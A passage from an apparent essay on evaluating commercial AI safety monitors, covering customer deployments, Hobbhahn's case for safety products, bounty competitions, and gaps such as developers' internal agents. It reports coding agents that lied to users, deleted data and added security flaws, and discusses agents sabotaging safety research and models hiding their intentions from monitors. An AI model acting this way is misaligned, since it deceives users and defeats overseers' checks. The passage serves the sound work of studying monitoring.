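A safety company's staff are also unusual users. They know what the monitor looks for, tolerate faults that would annoy a customer, and probably work with modern, well-organised code. Testing on Linux similarly left Coverity's founders unprepared for their customers' code.

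### Selling to ordinary businesses

Customers use a tool in more varied ways than its maker's staff can. In February 2026, Apollo Research launched its monitor with the networking company Tailscale. The announcement, *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), described coding agents in production that lied to their users, deleted data and introduced security flaws. Apollo Research has since analysed tens of thousands of real coding transcripts and identified more than 40 recurring kinds of failure. It also points out that a company can mostly return an agent to an earlier moment to see what would have happened under different rules, which it can't do with a human programmer, so flagged sessions make good test cases.

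In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn makes the general case for selling such tools. He compares AI safety with solar power, which needed scientific advances first and large-scale manufacturing and sales later. He thinks market feedback is now at least as useful as traditional research in some areas of safety. Problems that many customers have also produce more evidence, so a company can improve its product faster than if it waited for rare disasters.

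The argument depends on two kinds of transfer. First, lessons from today's models must apply to later models that can do AI research themselves. Hobbhahn expects this because he thinks those models will be larger versions of current ones. People who think safety mainly needs new theory have little reason to agree. Second, lessons from common problems must apply to rare and dangerous ones. Hobbhahn thinks they can if both problems need the same method, such as a well-calibrated monitor, or if the same protection works against both. For example, limits on what an employee can access also restrict a misaligned agent.

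Hobbhahn admits that nobody has yet verified this transfer in practice. In the studies of planted flaws, tools that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, which is a reason for caution. He thinks turning research into a product is a distraction if the lessons don't transfer.

He also warns that companies can get "pulled sideways" by profit. A company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that the developers will pay more for tests of ability or for tasks to train their models on. Another might build a monitor and discover that customers prefer to use it to improve their agents' performance. Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning, because a founder can nearly always think of a way the more profitable choice will help safety later.

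A commenter who was considering building safety monitors doubted that they would be a safety product, because they might mainly make AI reliable enough for businesses to use. The commenter suggested asking whether a developer that cared only about money would build the same thing. Someone defending Apollo's plan agreed that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful, but thought they were unlikely to speed up the development of the most advanced models, which hundreds of people at each developer work on full time. The commenter answered that more useful AI would still make it more profitable to develop such models.

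Both sides have a point, but they disagree about whether the product makes the world safer, and a monitor could mature quickly even if it didn't. The commenter's question still helps a maker predict which parts of the tool will mature. For example, ordinary customers don't do safety research, so they are unlikely to push for better detection of an agent that sabotages it.

### Public competitions

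Ordinary customers also attack their own monitors less than criminals would. A public competition can produce more attacks by paying people for each one that works. Entrants have methods that the maker's staff wouldn't think of, and the maker can add each successful attack to its tests as a confirmed miss. Anthropic offered bounties of this kind for its weapons classifiers.

The results are weak evidence of how a monitor performs in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 entries get past a monitor, its miss rate on real attacks could be much higher or lower than 5%, since entrants submit many versions of whatever works. Almost every entry is an attack, so the competition can't be used to estimate base rates or precision either. A maker could learn more by copying the game that Taylor and colleagues ran and also paying entrants for harmless cases that trigger an alarm. The entrants would still be people,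 so someone would have to train a model that hides its intentions to find out whether a monitor can catch one.

### What the substitutes supply

| Substitute | Base rates | Unforeseen inputs | Tolerance of alarms and delay | Adversaries | Confirmed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | No | Some | No | No | Yes, if retraining is possible |
| Planted flaws | No | Few | No | Yes, if a rival team plants them | Yes |
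| Maker's own use | Its own | Some | Its own staff's | Rarely | Some |
| Business customers | Theirs | Many | Yes | Some | Some |
| Public competitions | No | Many, but mostly attacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published records | Roughly, for chats | Some | No | Few | Rarely |

A maker can combine these sources, for example by planting failures in a customer's recorded sessions to measure misses and using the customer's ordinary work to measure false alarms.

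No combination of these methods covers a developer's unreleased models. Williams and colleagues could run recent ChatGPT conversations through a model before OpenAI released it, while outsiders have to wait for the release or an invitation. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the work of a developer's internal agents. GovAI notes that frontier companies increasingly use agents for safety research and model training. An agent at an ordinary business has no opportunity to sabotage the training of the next frontier model, so using a monitor at any number of these businesses cannot show whether it would catch such sabotage.

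Private training data is the third gap, and developers could partly close it without sharing the data. Goodfire has published its prediction method, so a developer could run the method on its own preference data, train the model as planned and report how accurate the predictions were. Goodfire would then know whether its results on Dolci hold for a frontier model.
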